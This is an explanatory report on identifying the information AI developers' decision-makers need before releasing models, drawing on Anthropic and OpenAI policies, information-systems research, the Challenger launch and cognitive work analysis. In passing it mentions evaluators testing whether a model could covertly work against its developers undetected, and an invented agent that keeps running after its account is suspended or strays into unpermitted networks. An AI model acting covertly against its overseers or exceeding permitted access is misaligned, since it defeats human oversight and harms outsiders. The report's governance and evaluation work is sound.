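# Identifying the information decision-makers need before releasing AI models, including needs they do not perceive

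## What is decided when an AI model is released, and who decides?

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually works for some time before anyone outside the company that built it can use it. During that time, a small number of people decide whether to release it, when, to whom, and with what protections. This is the release decision, which also covers holding a model back and withdrawing one that the public already has. A decision-maker is a person or body with authority to approve, reject or change a release. Many more people test, draft and advise, often with great influence but without that authority.

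Decision-makers rarely examine a model in depth themselves. They rely on findings, which are any results, observations or expert judgements that bear on the decision. Some findings come from evaluations, which are planned tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. A score on a hacking test is one example. Other findings come from elsewhere, such as an engineer's remark that the monitoring software went down over the weekend. The remark may matter more than the score, but it is less likely to reach the chief executive.

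*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the textbook order of risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria, identifies risks, analyses them, judges whether they are acceptable, and then reduces them until they are. Deployment decisions belong to the judging stage. With AI models the stages overlap, because the choice of users and safeguards changes the risk that decision-makers are judging.

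### The options, and the findings each one calls for

The last step in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, is a "go/no-go" decision, but developers have more than two options. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts past releases into six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's own servers, available to other software through an interface (an API), downloadable, and fully open. The more open the release, the more easily outsiders can study and audit the system, and the less control the developer has over how people use it. These levels describe how models reach the public. A company can also keep a model for its staff, delay its release, abandon it, or withdraw it after release.

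Internal use is also a kind of release, because employees give the model practical work on the company's own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research in sealed-off environments and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves on. The most important findings at this stage are whether the model stays within its instructions and whether anyone would notice if it did not. How well it refuses to help criminals matters less, because presumably few employees are criminals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists a "blocking" alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra, which comes before any internal use and tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

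When a developer gives only vetted outsiders access to a model, the main questions are who they are and what the developer can see them doing. According to the change log in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, an older standard from October 2024 called for intensive red-teaming of the company's more dangerous models before general access. In red-teaming, testers attack a model's safeguards as a malicious user would. For internal use and sufficiently trusted users, the standard called instead for a combination of access controls and monitoring. A red-teaming result that could stop a public launch might therefore have had little bearing on a release to a few trusted laboratories.

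A general release gives malicious users access too, so decision-makers need to know how hard it is to bypass the model's safeguards through prompting, and how quickly the company would catch users who succeed. A company that adds safeguards in order to release a model also needs evidence about those safeguards. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped re-running its capability tests on the safeguarded model, a practice it called flawed, and committed to assessing each safeguard separately. If the company plans to let people download the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its testers should also retrain the model as an attacker could, because outsiders will be able to do the same.

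A staged release spreads access over time. Solaiman recounts that in 2019 OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months and used the intervals for research with outside partners. A staged release only delays general release unless someone watches for particular signs of trouble between stages and has the power to stop the next one.

Anyone who chooses to delay a release needs to know what the extra weeks could reveal and whether the model is safe to keep running inside the company in the meantime. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on the company's scale of hacking ability. OpenAI tightened its controls before it had a firm answer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*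 (2026) explains that the company also stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused aspects of development over safety concerns.

There is no sharp line between cancelling a release and delaying it. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, a model whose remaining risk is too high stays unreleased unless further safeguards reduce the risk. This leaves open how long the company should keep trying. If the delay is long enough, a successor will usually replace the model without anyone formally cancelling it.

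Developers can undo only some releases. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access, but it cannot recall downloaded copies. Solaiman notes that Stability AI meant to offer its image model, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Decision-makers therefore need to know before a release whether they could undo it, and which signs after launch should make them do so.

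Companies combine these options. For Astra, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a delay, new safeguards, a plan for wide availability, and a small group of testers for the most advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying customers would follow within days. OpenAI's framework also requires it to reassess a model after launch if it lets customers retrain the model, publishes the weights or adds significant features, and the change makes its earlier reports out of date.

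### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. The company rewrote it in February 2026 and has amended it several times since; the latest version appears to be 3.4, dated 8 July 2026. Under that version, the company's subject experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. The company then asks staff, and usually trusted outsiders, for feedback on weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the deployment plans that depend on it.

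The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in who sits on the board, receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback only after the two officers have decided. Both bodies oversee the decision, but they must approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create.

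In April this year, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, and entitled it to regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). The timing of outside reviews somewhat weakens this power. An outside reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and has 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have usually made their decision. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust consider the report, but does not yet require this.

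Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) called for "separate internal reviewers" to comment on the draft report. In the July version, Anthropic promises only to solicit comprehensive internal feedback and no longer specifies that the reviewers must be separate. Anthropic described its April changes, which included one to its use of this feedback, as mostly clarifications, and its practice may be the same as before. Still, the change in wording bears directly on what decision-makers hear, because people who did not write a report are the most likely to see what is missing from it.

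Risk Reports are also due every three to six months, rather than at each launch. If Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving deployment decisions for individual launches.

### Who decides at OpenAI, and how Google compares

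OpenAI's latest published Preparedness Framework appears to be version 2, from April 2025. The company said in August 2026 that it would develop the framework further, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that another version was in preparation. The description below may therefore soon be out of date.

Under the 2025 text, every covered model goes through automated tests, and the results form a Capabilities Report. If the model needs safeguards against severe harm, a Safeguards Report describes those safeguards, how well they work, and what risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can ask for deeper research before it judges a model's capabilities. After reviewing the safeguards, it can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find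 them insufficient and propose different conditions. It may also bring in independent experts to examine the evidence.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The group cannot make these decisions, and OpenAI's leaders can act without its participation. They also appoint its members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The board of the company's Irish subsidiary also has an oversight role for European purposes, under the OpenAI governance framework.

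Under the 2025 text of OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews each deployment that the framework covers. In November 2026 OpenAI described its safety reviews more loosely, writing that its determinations "may be reviewed with" the group. The new wording could reflect a change of practice or the ordinary vagueness of a public post.

At both companies, the chief executive ordinarily has the last word, though advisory or oversight bodies also have a role. Anthropic's policy has a second officer make the decision with the chief executive, while OpenAI's safety group only makes a recommendation. Both chief executives depend on reports that other people write. If the experts leave something out and no reviewer catches it, the chief executive has to notice the gap unaided.

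Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis for business readers, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their most capable hacking configurations out of general release and offer them through programmes for vetted users. Google, whose models come from its Google DeepMind laboratory, gives vetted security defenders access to a system called Flash Cyber.

### Others who test and decide

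A growing number of outsiders supply findings but have no vote on release. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether a model could work covertly against its developers without the safeguards catching it. Help Net Security reported that in August OpenAI also committed to asking government agencies to evaluate Astra's hacking abilities before deployment.

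Governments also make decisions when they set conditions for a release or forbid one, as do business customers, who must judge whether a model is fit to put into their own products. Customers need different information than the developer does, and often have less. Futurum Group warns buyers that off-the-shelf products lag behind what the laboratories know their models can do. The developer decides before customers do and largely determines what they can choose from, so the rest of this report focuses on the developer's decision.

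### What decision-makers want, what they get and what they need

Suppose a company is about to give a model with strong hacking skills to fifty security firms. The chief executive wants to know how good the model is at breaking into systems, and whether a competitor already sells something similar. The safety team gives her the test scores and the share of criminal requests the model refuses. That share comes from tests of the public version, but the firms will get a version that refuses far less, so the figure is of little use in deciding on this release.

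She needs to know how quickly the company would notice a stranger using a customer's account, which nobody has measured because nobody asked. The firms were vetted, but a stolen password would give the model to someone who wasn't. Solaiman noted a closely related problem in 2023, which is that a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their logins. The choice between fifty firms and five may depend on how quickly the company would detect such access.

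An information requirement describes such a need precisely enough for someone to act on it. It states who must know what, by when, and how reliably, for a decision to go well. In the example, it might state that before the first firm gets access, the chief executive must know how long the company takes to detect a stolen account, based on a trial in which testers take over several accounts without warning the monitoring team.

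This is also an unperceived need, an information requirement that the decision-maker does not recognise and so would not ask for. Someone else in the company may recognise it, such as a security engineer who has worried about stolen accounts for months. Often, however, decision-makers do know what information they are missing. If the chief executive had asked for the detection time and the team had run out of days to measure it, she would know that she lacked the answer, and could delay the launch or start with five firms. Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people might misuse their AI systems, so the stolen password is unlikely to be a rare case.

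## Why is it not enough to ask decision-makers what they need?

Asking the chief executive, a few weeks before the launch, what she would like to know may not uncover a need like the detection time. Businesses tried this approach in the 1960s, when they began to install computers that produced reports for managers. Designers asked managers what information they wanted and built systems to supply it. According to *Management Misinformation Systems* (Ackoff, 1967), most of these systems were disappointing and some failed outright. Ackoff traced the trouble to five assumptions the designers made, including the assumption that managers need the information they want.

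### Why people ask for too much

In Ackoff's view, managers can know what information they need only if they are aware of every type of decision they should be making and have an adequate model of each, meaning an account of what affects the outcome and how. Few managers meet both conditions. The less people understand something, the more variables they need to explain it, so a manager who does not understand what he controls asks for everything to be safe. The designer of the information system, who understands it even less, tries to provide even more.

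His example is an oil company that wanted to forecast sales at future service stations. Its market researchers asked the marketing managers which variables mattered, and the managers named almost seventy. The researchers added about half that number, compared them all with sales at existing stations, and built a forecasting equation from the roughly 35 that had a statistically significant connection. An operations research team then made a model from just one of the variables, traffic flow, and it predicted sales better than the equation did. The team later explained sales by how much time customers thought they would lose by stopping, which also explained why nearly all the other variables were relevant.

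Traffic flow was on the list from early on, but so were about a hundred other things, and nobody could pick it out without some idea of why drivers stop at one station and pass another. An AI company that asks its executives which evaluations they want to see could easily end up with a similar list.

A long list also does harm, because managers already receive more than they can read. Ackoff calculated that he received an average of 43 hours of unsolicited reading a week. In a small experiment, he and a few colleagues had experienced writers shorten eight operations research articles, then tested graduate students on them. Students who read a version cut to a third of the original length did no worse than those who read the full article. With the weaker articles, students who read only the abstract did better. Only two students read each version of each article, so this proves little, but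 it suggests that reading more of some documents leaves people worse informed.

Ackoff's remedy was to start with the decision. The analyst charts the decisions that an organisation ought to make and how they depend on one another, then models each one to identify which information is relevant. Some decision models can find the best option, or at least compare the options. When nobody can build an adequate model, as is probably the case for most release decisions, people must either do research or use their judgement to guess what is relevant. Ackoff also wanted every decision recorded with its predicted outcome, so that managers could later compare the prediction with what happened. He wanted information systems to report anything that departed from expectations, whether or not anyone had asked about it.

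### When people know that something is missing

Librarians had met the same problem at the reference desk. *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1968) describes four levels of need. A person starts with a visceral need, a vague and perhaps unconscious dissatisfaction that they probably could not put into words. This becomes a conscious need, a rambling idea of what they are unsure about, and then a formalised need, which they can state as a concrete question. Finally, they reshape the question into a compromised need to fit what they think the library can deliver, such as a particular book or report. Taylor had already described these levels in earlier work, where he credited them partly to another author. They did not come from the interviews with librarians that fill much of the 1968 paper.

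But the interviews do contain good examples of the last level. One person asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* and turned out to be working on a company proposal about commercial aviation. Another asked whether a certain place existed, and the librarian ended up searching for material on rat repellents. Most of the librarians thought it critical to find out why someone wanted the information, because people who cannot say what they want can often explain what they want it for.

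A chief executive who asks for the model's hacking score may be doing much the same as the reader who asked for *Aviation Week*. She asks for the score because she knows her evaluation team produces hacking scores. She may actually be worried that a customer will use the model to attack a hospital, and the score is little help in estimating how likely that is.

In *ASK for Information Retrieval* (1982), which set out a design for a computer search system, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks argued that a need for information begins with an "anomalous state of knowledge", in which someone with a problem recognises that they do not know enough to solve it. They usually cannot specify what would fill the gap, because that would take the very knowledge they lack. The search systems of the time looked for the document that best matched a request, as if the request described the ideal answer. Belkin and colleagues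 proposed that people describe their problem instead, and let the system work out what was missing. The researchers judged that ordinary matching would obviously suit the needs of only two of the 35 people in their study.

An interviewer can therefore learn more by asking a decision-maker what she is trying to achieve than by asking what information she wants. But Belkin's theory covers only gaps in knowledge that a person has recognised, and Taylor's readers had noticed enough of a gap to go to the desk. The chief executive with the fifty security firms does not realise that she needs to know the detection time, and she could describe her problem at length without mentioning stolen accounts.

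### When asking is enough

Asking people what information they need sometimes works, and it is the simplest of the four broad strategies in *Strategies for information requirements determination* (Davis, 1982). The other three are to start from an existing information system, to work out the needs from the activities the information will support, or to let people try an early version of a system and learn from what happens.

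*The Process of Systems Design*, a 1985 New York University working paper, identifies three assumptions behind asking people what they need: they have a satisfactory way to structure their problem, the analyst can remove their biases, and the two understand each other. *Commentary on the Problem of Information Requirements for Computer Applications* (Davis and Monroe, 1987) lists reasons why managers often struggle to explain their needs, including inadequate mental models and the difficulty of analysing a decision completely. *Cognitive Models of System Design* (Turner, 1986) adds office politics, since people do not always say freely what they know or want.

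Davis advised choosing a strategy for determining requirements that fits the uncertainty of the project, as El Louadi, Galletta and Sampler (1998) describe in *An empirical validation of a contingency model for information requirements determination*. Asking is enough when the requirements are stable and people understand them well, but the analyst has to experiment when nobody can be sure of them.

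Decision-makers can probably say what they need for a minor update to a model that the company has released several times before, but probably not for the first model with a dangerous new ability. If the report on that new model is based on the last release report, which is Davis's second strategy, it will have the same gaps. That may be why the chief executive received a refusal rate for the wrong version of the model.

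### Four kinds of unperceived need

Decision-makers sometimes don't ask for information because they don't see that they have a decision to make. Ackoff found a company that chose between making a part and buying it only when the part first went into stock. It never reviewed the choice, even after twenty years for some parts, so nobody asked about spare capacity in the workshop or suppliers' delivery times. The time it takes to detect a stolen account is another need that decision-makers can miss for this reason.

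In other cases, decision-makers have a proxy that seems to answer their question. The refusal rate was measured on a version of the model that the fifty firms would not use, yet it looked like evidence of how the model would respond to a criminal. Decision-makers are less likely to notice a misleading number than a missing one, because people who already have a number rarely ask for another.

A decision-maker may also know a fact without realizing that it matters to the decision. The chief executive might have read that one of the fifty firms suffered a break-in last year, but never connected this with the release. Something similar seems to have happened in 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model although some testers had said it felt slightly off.

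Sometimes a colleague has the answer, but the decision-maker does not know there is anything to ask. For example, a security engineer may have worried about stolen accounts for months.

The right remedy depends on which kind of need the company has. A new evaluation could supply the detection time if nobody has measured it, but would waste a week if the engineer already has the figure. The chief executive who has read about the break-in needs someone to point out the connection, and more testing would not do that.

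### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber-like O-rings, a main one and a backup, kept hot gas from escaping at each joint. On earlier flights gas had got past the first ring. Some engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, suspected that cold left the rings too stiff to seal in time. The forecast for the launch was about 31°F, just below freezing, and the coldest joint on any earlier flight had been 53°F.

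The evening before the launch, people at Thiokol and two NASA centres discussed the cold by telephone for three hours. The Thiokol engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA asked Thiokol to reconsider, and Thiokol's managers then approved the launch over the engineers' objections. They told NASA that the temperature data were inconclusive.

The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley reanalysed those data in 1989. In their introduction, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching note, they write that a plot of seven earlier flights with heat damage to the rings played an important role in the discussion. The plot showed the number of damaged rings on each flight against the temperature of the joint. The flight at 53°F had three damaged rings, a flight at 75°F had two, and the five flights in between had one each. The points formed a U, and people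 concluded that temperature had no visible effect.

The plot left out every flight without damage because the people who made it thought those flights held no information about temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called this a mistake. All four launches below 65°F had damaged rings, while most of the warmer launches had none, so a plot that includes the undamaged flights shows that damage was more common in the cold instead of showing a U. Everyone in the discussion presumably knew that most flights had gone well, but they did not see what those flights had to do with the forecast. The U also depended heavily on the flight at 75°F, and Cherry wonders what people would have made of the original plot if that flight had damaged one ring instead of two.

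Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley thought the most important question was how likely the joints were to fail catastrophically at 31°F. From the record of 23 earlier launches, they estimated a probability of at least 13%, compared with at least 2% if NASA had waited until the temperature reached 60°F. The 31°F estimate is less reliable than the 60°F one because it extends the trend 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, but even a rough figure that high would have been hard to ignore.

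There is little sign that anyone asked for such a figure that evening. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) lists NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis among the causes of the accident, and quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying that statistics "don't count for anything".

Technicians also relied on a misleading proxy when they checked the boosters' joints. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch, describe how technicians tested each joint by pumping air between its two rings. Putty inside the joint could hold the air back, so a joint could pass even if its first ring was not sealing. After Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, raised this possibility, the test pressure went up from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. Managers later chose 100, although tests had shown that the putty could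 withstand 150. On one flight in 1985, a ring that had never sealed burned through, and the check at 100 had not caught it.

Colleagues also did not pass on some of what they knew. In 1982 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, stopped counting the second ring in certain joints as a reliable backup. Nobody told Thiokol's engineers. The change made no practical difference, because NASA then waived the stricter rule that came with it.

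### What the engineers could have known

All this is much easier to see now than it was in 1986. In his book *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data, blamed the engineers. He argued that they had the right theory but didn't show it in any of their 13 charts, and that a single plot of damage against temperature for every flight would have stopped the launch.

Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's plot. They had calculated ring temperatures for only two earlier flights, 53°F and 75°F. In September 1985 Boisjoly had listed the data they wanted, including the air temperature at each launch, but they received none of it. Air temperatures alone would not have been enough, because the rings warm up slowly. The air was 64°F at the launch where the rings were 53°F.

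This account is hard to reconcile with the one by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. If the engineers knew only two ring temperatures, it is unclear how the discussion could have included a plot of seven. Boisjoly had an obvious interest in defending the engineers, but there is other support for the claim about the two temperatures. Tufte himself counted 92% of the temperature data as missing from the charts.

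Cold was also only one of several possible causes. The damage had appeared in different joints and at different places around them, the putty had changed when regulators banned asbestos, and the higher test pressure could push a ring out of position. The test results conflicted. In a bench experiment in early 1985, when two plates compressing a ring moved apart, the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. But the joints held in four full-scale ground firings with the rings at 47°F to 50°F.

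This is a persuasive defence of the engineers. They saw that they needed the launch temperatures and asked for them four months before the accident. The people who could have supplied the data and those who approved the launch did not see the need. An AI company has a slightly different reason to study the case, which is to learn whether anyone in September 1985 could have known, without hindsight, that the launch temperatures were worth looking up. Boisjoly's request suggests that someone could. But the temperatures were one of many items on his list, much as traffic flow was at the oil company, and nothing showed that they would matter most.

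The information the decision-makers needed also depended on what they thought someone had to prove. The engineers argued that nobody should fly so far outside past experience, and two temperatures were enough to support that argument. Robison and colleagues argue that NASA in effect wanted proof that the flight would fail, although participants in the call disagree about whether the burden of proof shifted this way. An AI company also has to choose what must be proved before a release. If it releases a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, missing evidence of danger counts in favour of release, and nobody has much reason to look for it.

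### Does an analyst know any better?

If decision-makers cannot be relied on to list their own needs, someone else has to help, and they can fairly ask what qualifies that person. A chief executive knows her company, its customers and its competitors far better than a visiting analyst does. Ackoff himself wrote that designers understand a manager's problem even less than the manager does. The historian Haigh describes how the "systems men" who promoted management information systems claimed an objective expertise, like that of engineers, in what was really management. An executive might reasonably suspect an information analyst of making the same claim.

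Analysts also disagree with one another. Turner gave experienced students the same design problem and found many more differences than similarities in their solutions. Some of the students' assumptions contradicted the problem's written description. Each student could explain their reasoning clearly but could not persuade the others. In other experiments that Turner reviews, experienced designers produced similarly varied results, with errors and unwarranted assumptions. Listing what a decision-maker needs to know is a smaller job than designing a whole information system, as these people did, but there is little reason to expect two analysts to produce the same list.

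Lyytinen and Grover (2017) object to Ackoff's whole approach in *Management Misinformation Systems*, an essay that borrows his title. They argue that a model of the decision can become a constraint in new and fast-changing situations. Because data are now so cheap to store, they think managers should gather them widely and discover what they need along the way. In one of their examples, the supermarket chain Tesco kept selling a loss-making bread after noticing that the people who bought it were highly profitable customers. An analyst whose model covered only the profit on each product would have recommended dropping the bread.

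This is good advice for information that takes almost no effort to collect, such as the logs of how a company's own staff use a model before its release. It is less helpful for evaluations, which take up skilled people's time in the weeks before a launch. Nobody can run every evaluation, so whoever chooses among them needs at least a rough idea of what the release decision depends on.

An analyst can help the executive without knowing more than she does, by writing down what would change her decision and why, in a form that she and her colleagues can check. The detection time belongs on the list because her choice between releasing the model to fifty firms and releasing it to five may depend on it. If she would release the model to all fifty whatever the detection time, she can cross that item off.

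An outsider can also ask questions that insiders are embarrassed to ask. Ackoff tells of a company chairman who wanted to know whether one of his divisions really needed several million dollars' worth of new computers for its stock-control system. Ackoff asked for a list of overstocked parts and some graph paper. Within a day he had shown that the system's program mixed up the maximum stock level and the reorder level, and that the system cost the company almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced. The division's managers could have asked the same simple questions, but did not feel competent to. Ackoff chose his own success stories, however, and analysts who found nothing useful had less reason to publish.

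He also insisted that managers help design their information systems, and that everyone assume these systems will be deficient and plan how to detect and correct their faults. Decision-makers have much more reason to listen to an analyst who works this way than to one who hands over a finished list. Turner's results are also a reason to have two analysts work separately. Where their lists differ, one analyst may have found a need that the other missed, or may have made a mistake, and the decision-maker is often the best person to say which.

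## How does cognitive work analysis derive information needs from the work itself?

If decision-makers cannot list everything they need to know, an analyst can look for it in their work. Cognitive work analysis is a family of methods for deriving what people need to know from the purposes of their work and from its constraints, the limits they must respect for the work to succeed. Cognitive work analysts begin one step earlier than Ackoff, who started from the decisions a manager ought to make. They start with the system those decisions affect, so they sometimes find a decision that nobody had noticed.

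### From faulty equipment to unforeseen events

The method comes from Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, where the engineer Jens Rasmussen led a group doing research for a planned nuclear power programme. *Cognitive Work Analysis* (Naikar, 2011) traces it to the early 1960s, when the group was studying the reliability of reactor equipment. The engineers found that they could design extremely reliable hardware, but accidents still happened.

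To find out why, they examined 29 cases from the nuclear industry and 100 from air transport. Human error accounted for about three quarters of the accidents. People made these errors in unfamiliar situations that the designers had not foreseen, so nobody could have given them a procedure to follow. In nearly all the cases, they could have coped if they had known the system's actual state. This is easier to judge after an accident than before one, but it led the group to start working out what information would help people in situations that no designer had imagined.

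A procedure is little help in an unforeseen situation, because it lists the steps for a situation that someone has already thought of. Rasmussen's group wanted to describe what stays the same whatever happens, such as what the system is for and what its equipment can do. Such a description is like a map of a town, which you can still use to find the railway station when a road is closed. An AI company's launch checklist is closer to a set of directions, which are useless if they take you down the closed road. People write the checklist with earlier launches in mind, so one for chatbots may contain nothing about a model that can run commands on a customer's computers.

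In the 1970s the group studied how people find their way around a complex system. Rasmussen and his colleague Jensen gave faulty electronic instruments of eight types to six professional technicians and asked them to think aloud as they looked for the faults. The researchers recorded 45 cases and analysed 30 in detail. The technicians kept switching between what the equipment was for and what its parts were doing, and between the whole machine and single components. They usually thought about purposes when they looked at the whole and about physical details when they looked at a component. One technician started with a computer that could not communicate with its tape or disk and traced the fault to a short-circuited transistor.

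That technician could follow the fault all the way down alone. In an AI company, the chief executive thinks mostly about what a release is for, while a security engineer thinks about passwords and log files. Each may understand their own part of the problem well without seeing how the two connect.

### The five phases

The engineer Kim Vicente set out cognitive work analysis in an influential 1999 book. The method has five phases, each dealing with a different kind of constraint.

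The first phase, work domain analysis, produces an abstraction hierarchy, which maps a system from its purposes down to its physical parts, in levels linked as means to ends. The second phase, control task analysis, covers what people must do in that system. It produces decision ladders, which are diagrams of the steps from noticing that a decision is needed to acting on it.

In the third phase, strategies analysis, the analyst maps the different ways to do each task, including good ones that people avoid. The Danish technicians, for example, seldom formed a hypothesis about a fault and tested it, because this took a lot of mental effort. A safety team can judge a safeguard by comparing its refusal rate with the previous model's, or by having skilled people attack it for a week. The two approaches require different information, and a team that has only used the first may not know what the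 second requires.

The fourth phase, social organisation and cooperation analysis, identifies possible ways to divide the work among people and machines. The analyst considers who has the skills, who can get the information, and who has time. The fifth, worker competencies analysis, covers what people can do automatically, what they do by rule, and what they have to reason out. The results help designers decide how to present information and how to train people.

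Analysts do not have to complete every phase. The first two are the most useful for finding missing information, and the example below uses only these.

### An illustration: an agent for fifty security firms

Suppose the company with fifty security firms as customers plans to let them use its model as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself and runs commands on real computers. The firms will use it to look for weaknesses in their clients' networks. The details and figures in this example are invented.

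The analyst must first define what the company is releasing. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to justifying the safety of advanced AI systems, recommends that developers describe the model, the other software, people and procedures around it, and the setting in which they will deploy it. In this case, the release consists of a version of the agent that refuses very little, the firms' accounts, the company's monitoring software, and the staff who respond to its alarms. The analyst then fills in the five levels using company documents and conversations with the people who do the work.

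| Level | Contents for this release |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Help the firms make their clients' networks safer; keep the agent from harming anyone else |
| Values used to judge success | Weaknesses fixed before criminals find them; little damage to outsiders |
| Functions | Finding weaknesses; restricting access to approved people; keeping the agent inside permitted networks; noticing misuse and stopping it |
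| Processes | Logging in; checking targets against a list; scanning logs for odd behaviour; reviewing alarms; suspending accounts |
| Resources | The model; passwords; lists of permitted networks; logs; monitoring software; two reviewers who work on weekdays |

The items above any item give the reason for it, and those below give the means of achieving it. For example, the company has two reviewers to review alarms, and it reviews alarms to notice misuse and so limit the damage to outsiders. Each link contains an assumption that the lower item is good enough for the higher one. The analyst turns that assumption into a question and finds out what evidence the company has for the answer. Following the purpose of not harming anyone else down through the levels gives four questions.

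| Link | Question | Evidence the company has |
|---|---|---|
| From avoiding harm to limiting damage | How quickly could a thief do damage with the agent? | In tests, the agent took about four hours to break into a small company's network |
| From limiting damage to noticing and stopping misuse | How long would a thief have the agent before losing access? | None |
| From noticing misuse to scanning logs | How often does the software flag a stolen account at a security firm? | A detection rate for ordinary customers |
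| From reviewing alarms to the two reviewers | Who reads an alarm at 3 a.m. on a Sunday? | Nobody does, as the monitoring team knows |

The second question is about detection time, which the chief executive did not think to ask about. An analyst could reach it by considering how the company would limit the damage from any misuse, without hearing the engineer's worries about stolen passwords. But the example is invented and its answer was known, so it cannot show that a real analyst would find the question.

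The first answer helps show how good the second needs to be. If a break-in takes four hours, cutting off a thief within an hour would prevent most of the damage, and it hardly matters whether it takes 20 minutes or 40. But if someone steals a password at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads the alarm until 9 a.m. on Monday, the thief has the agent for 63 hours, long enough to break into 15 small companies one after another, or many more if the account can run several agents at once. The information requirement can therefore be more exact. The chief executive must know whether the company can cut off a thief within an hour at any time of the week, so the unannounced trials have to include a weekend.

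The evidence for the third question is misleading. The monitoring software can easily detect hacking among ordinary customers because they rarely do it, but a thief at a security firm would blend in because hacking is routine there. To get a usable figure, the company would have to test the software on real security firms' activity. The fourth question needs no evaluation, because the monitoring team already has the answer and only has to pass it on.

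Other links reveal needs unrelated to stolen passwords. The company plans to stop misuse by suspending accounts. Suspension prevents logins but may not stop an agent that is already halfway through a task. When the engineers built the account system, customers could only chat with the model, so a suspended customer left nothing running. Nobody has checked whether an agent now keeps working after the account is suspended. The answer would also matter if an agent strayed into the wrong network by itself. A morning's test would probably be enough to find out.

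The same analysis applies to the purpose of making clients' networks safer. The company has measured how many weaknesses the agent finds, but the networks' safety depends on how many the clients fix. If the firms find weaknesses faster than their clients can fix them, they will accumulate long lists of unfixed weaknesses, which would themselves be worth stealing. A safety team that looked only for dangers in the model could easily miss this risk.

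A link without a measurement does not always reveal an unperceived need. The chief executive may already know about the gap and have accepted it, or the answer may not affect her choice. Even this small example would have dozens of links if the analyst wrote them all out, so the company would have to rank the questions before testing anything.

### The decision ladder for the same release

An abstraction hierarchy leaves out the decision, so the analyst also draws a decision ladder. The ladder starts at the first sign that something needs attention, rises to weighing goals at the top, then comes down to action. Naikar gives an example for flying an aircraft, with questions at each stage. Is there a threat to the aircraft's safety? Where is it now? Could it change its route? Which goal comes first? What steps will get it to its new position?

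For the agent, the full ladder has eight steps:

1. Notice that a decision is due. The firms have asked for access, and the launch is on the calendar for the end of the month.
2. Gather the facts, such as the hacking score, the refusal rate and the detection rate.
3. Work out what state things are in. Did the testers examine the version that the firms will get? Could the company cut off a thief in time?
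4. Predict what would happen under each option, including a release to all fifty firms, a release to five, and a delay.
5. Weigh the options against the purposes, and decide how much risk to outsiders is acceptable for the sake of safer networks.
6. Choose the state to aim for, such as five firms using the agent while someone watches for alarms day and night.
7. Decide what has to be done to get there. The company must hire more reviewers and find out whether suspending an account stops a running agent.
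8. Put the tasks in order and carry them out, so that nobody gets access until the reviewers are in place and the suspension test has succeeded.

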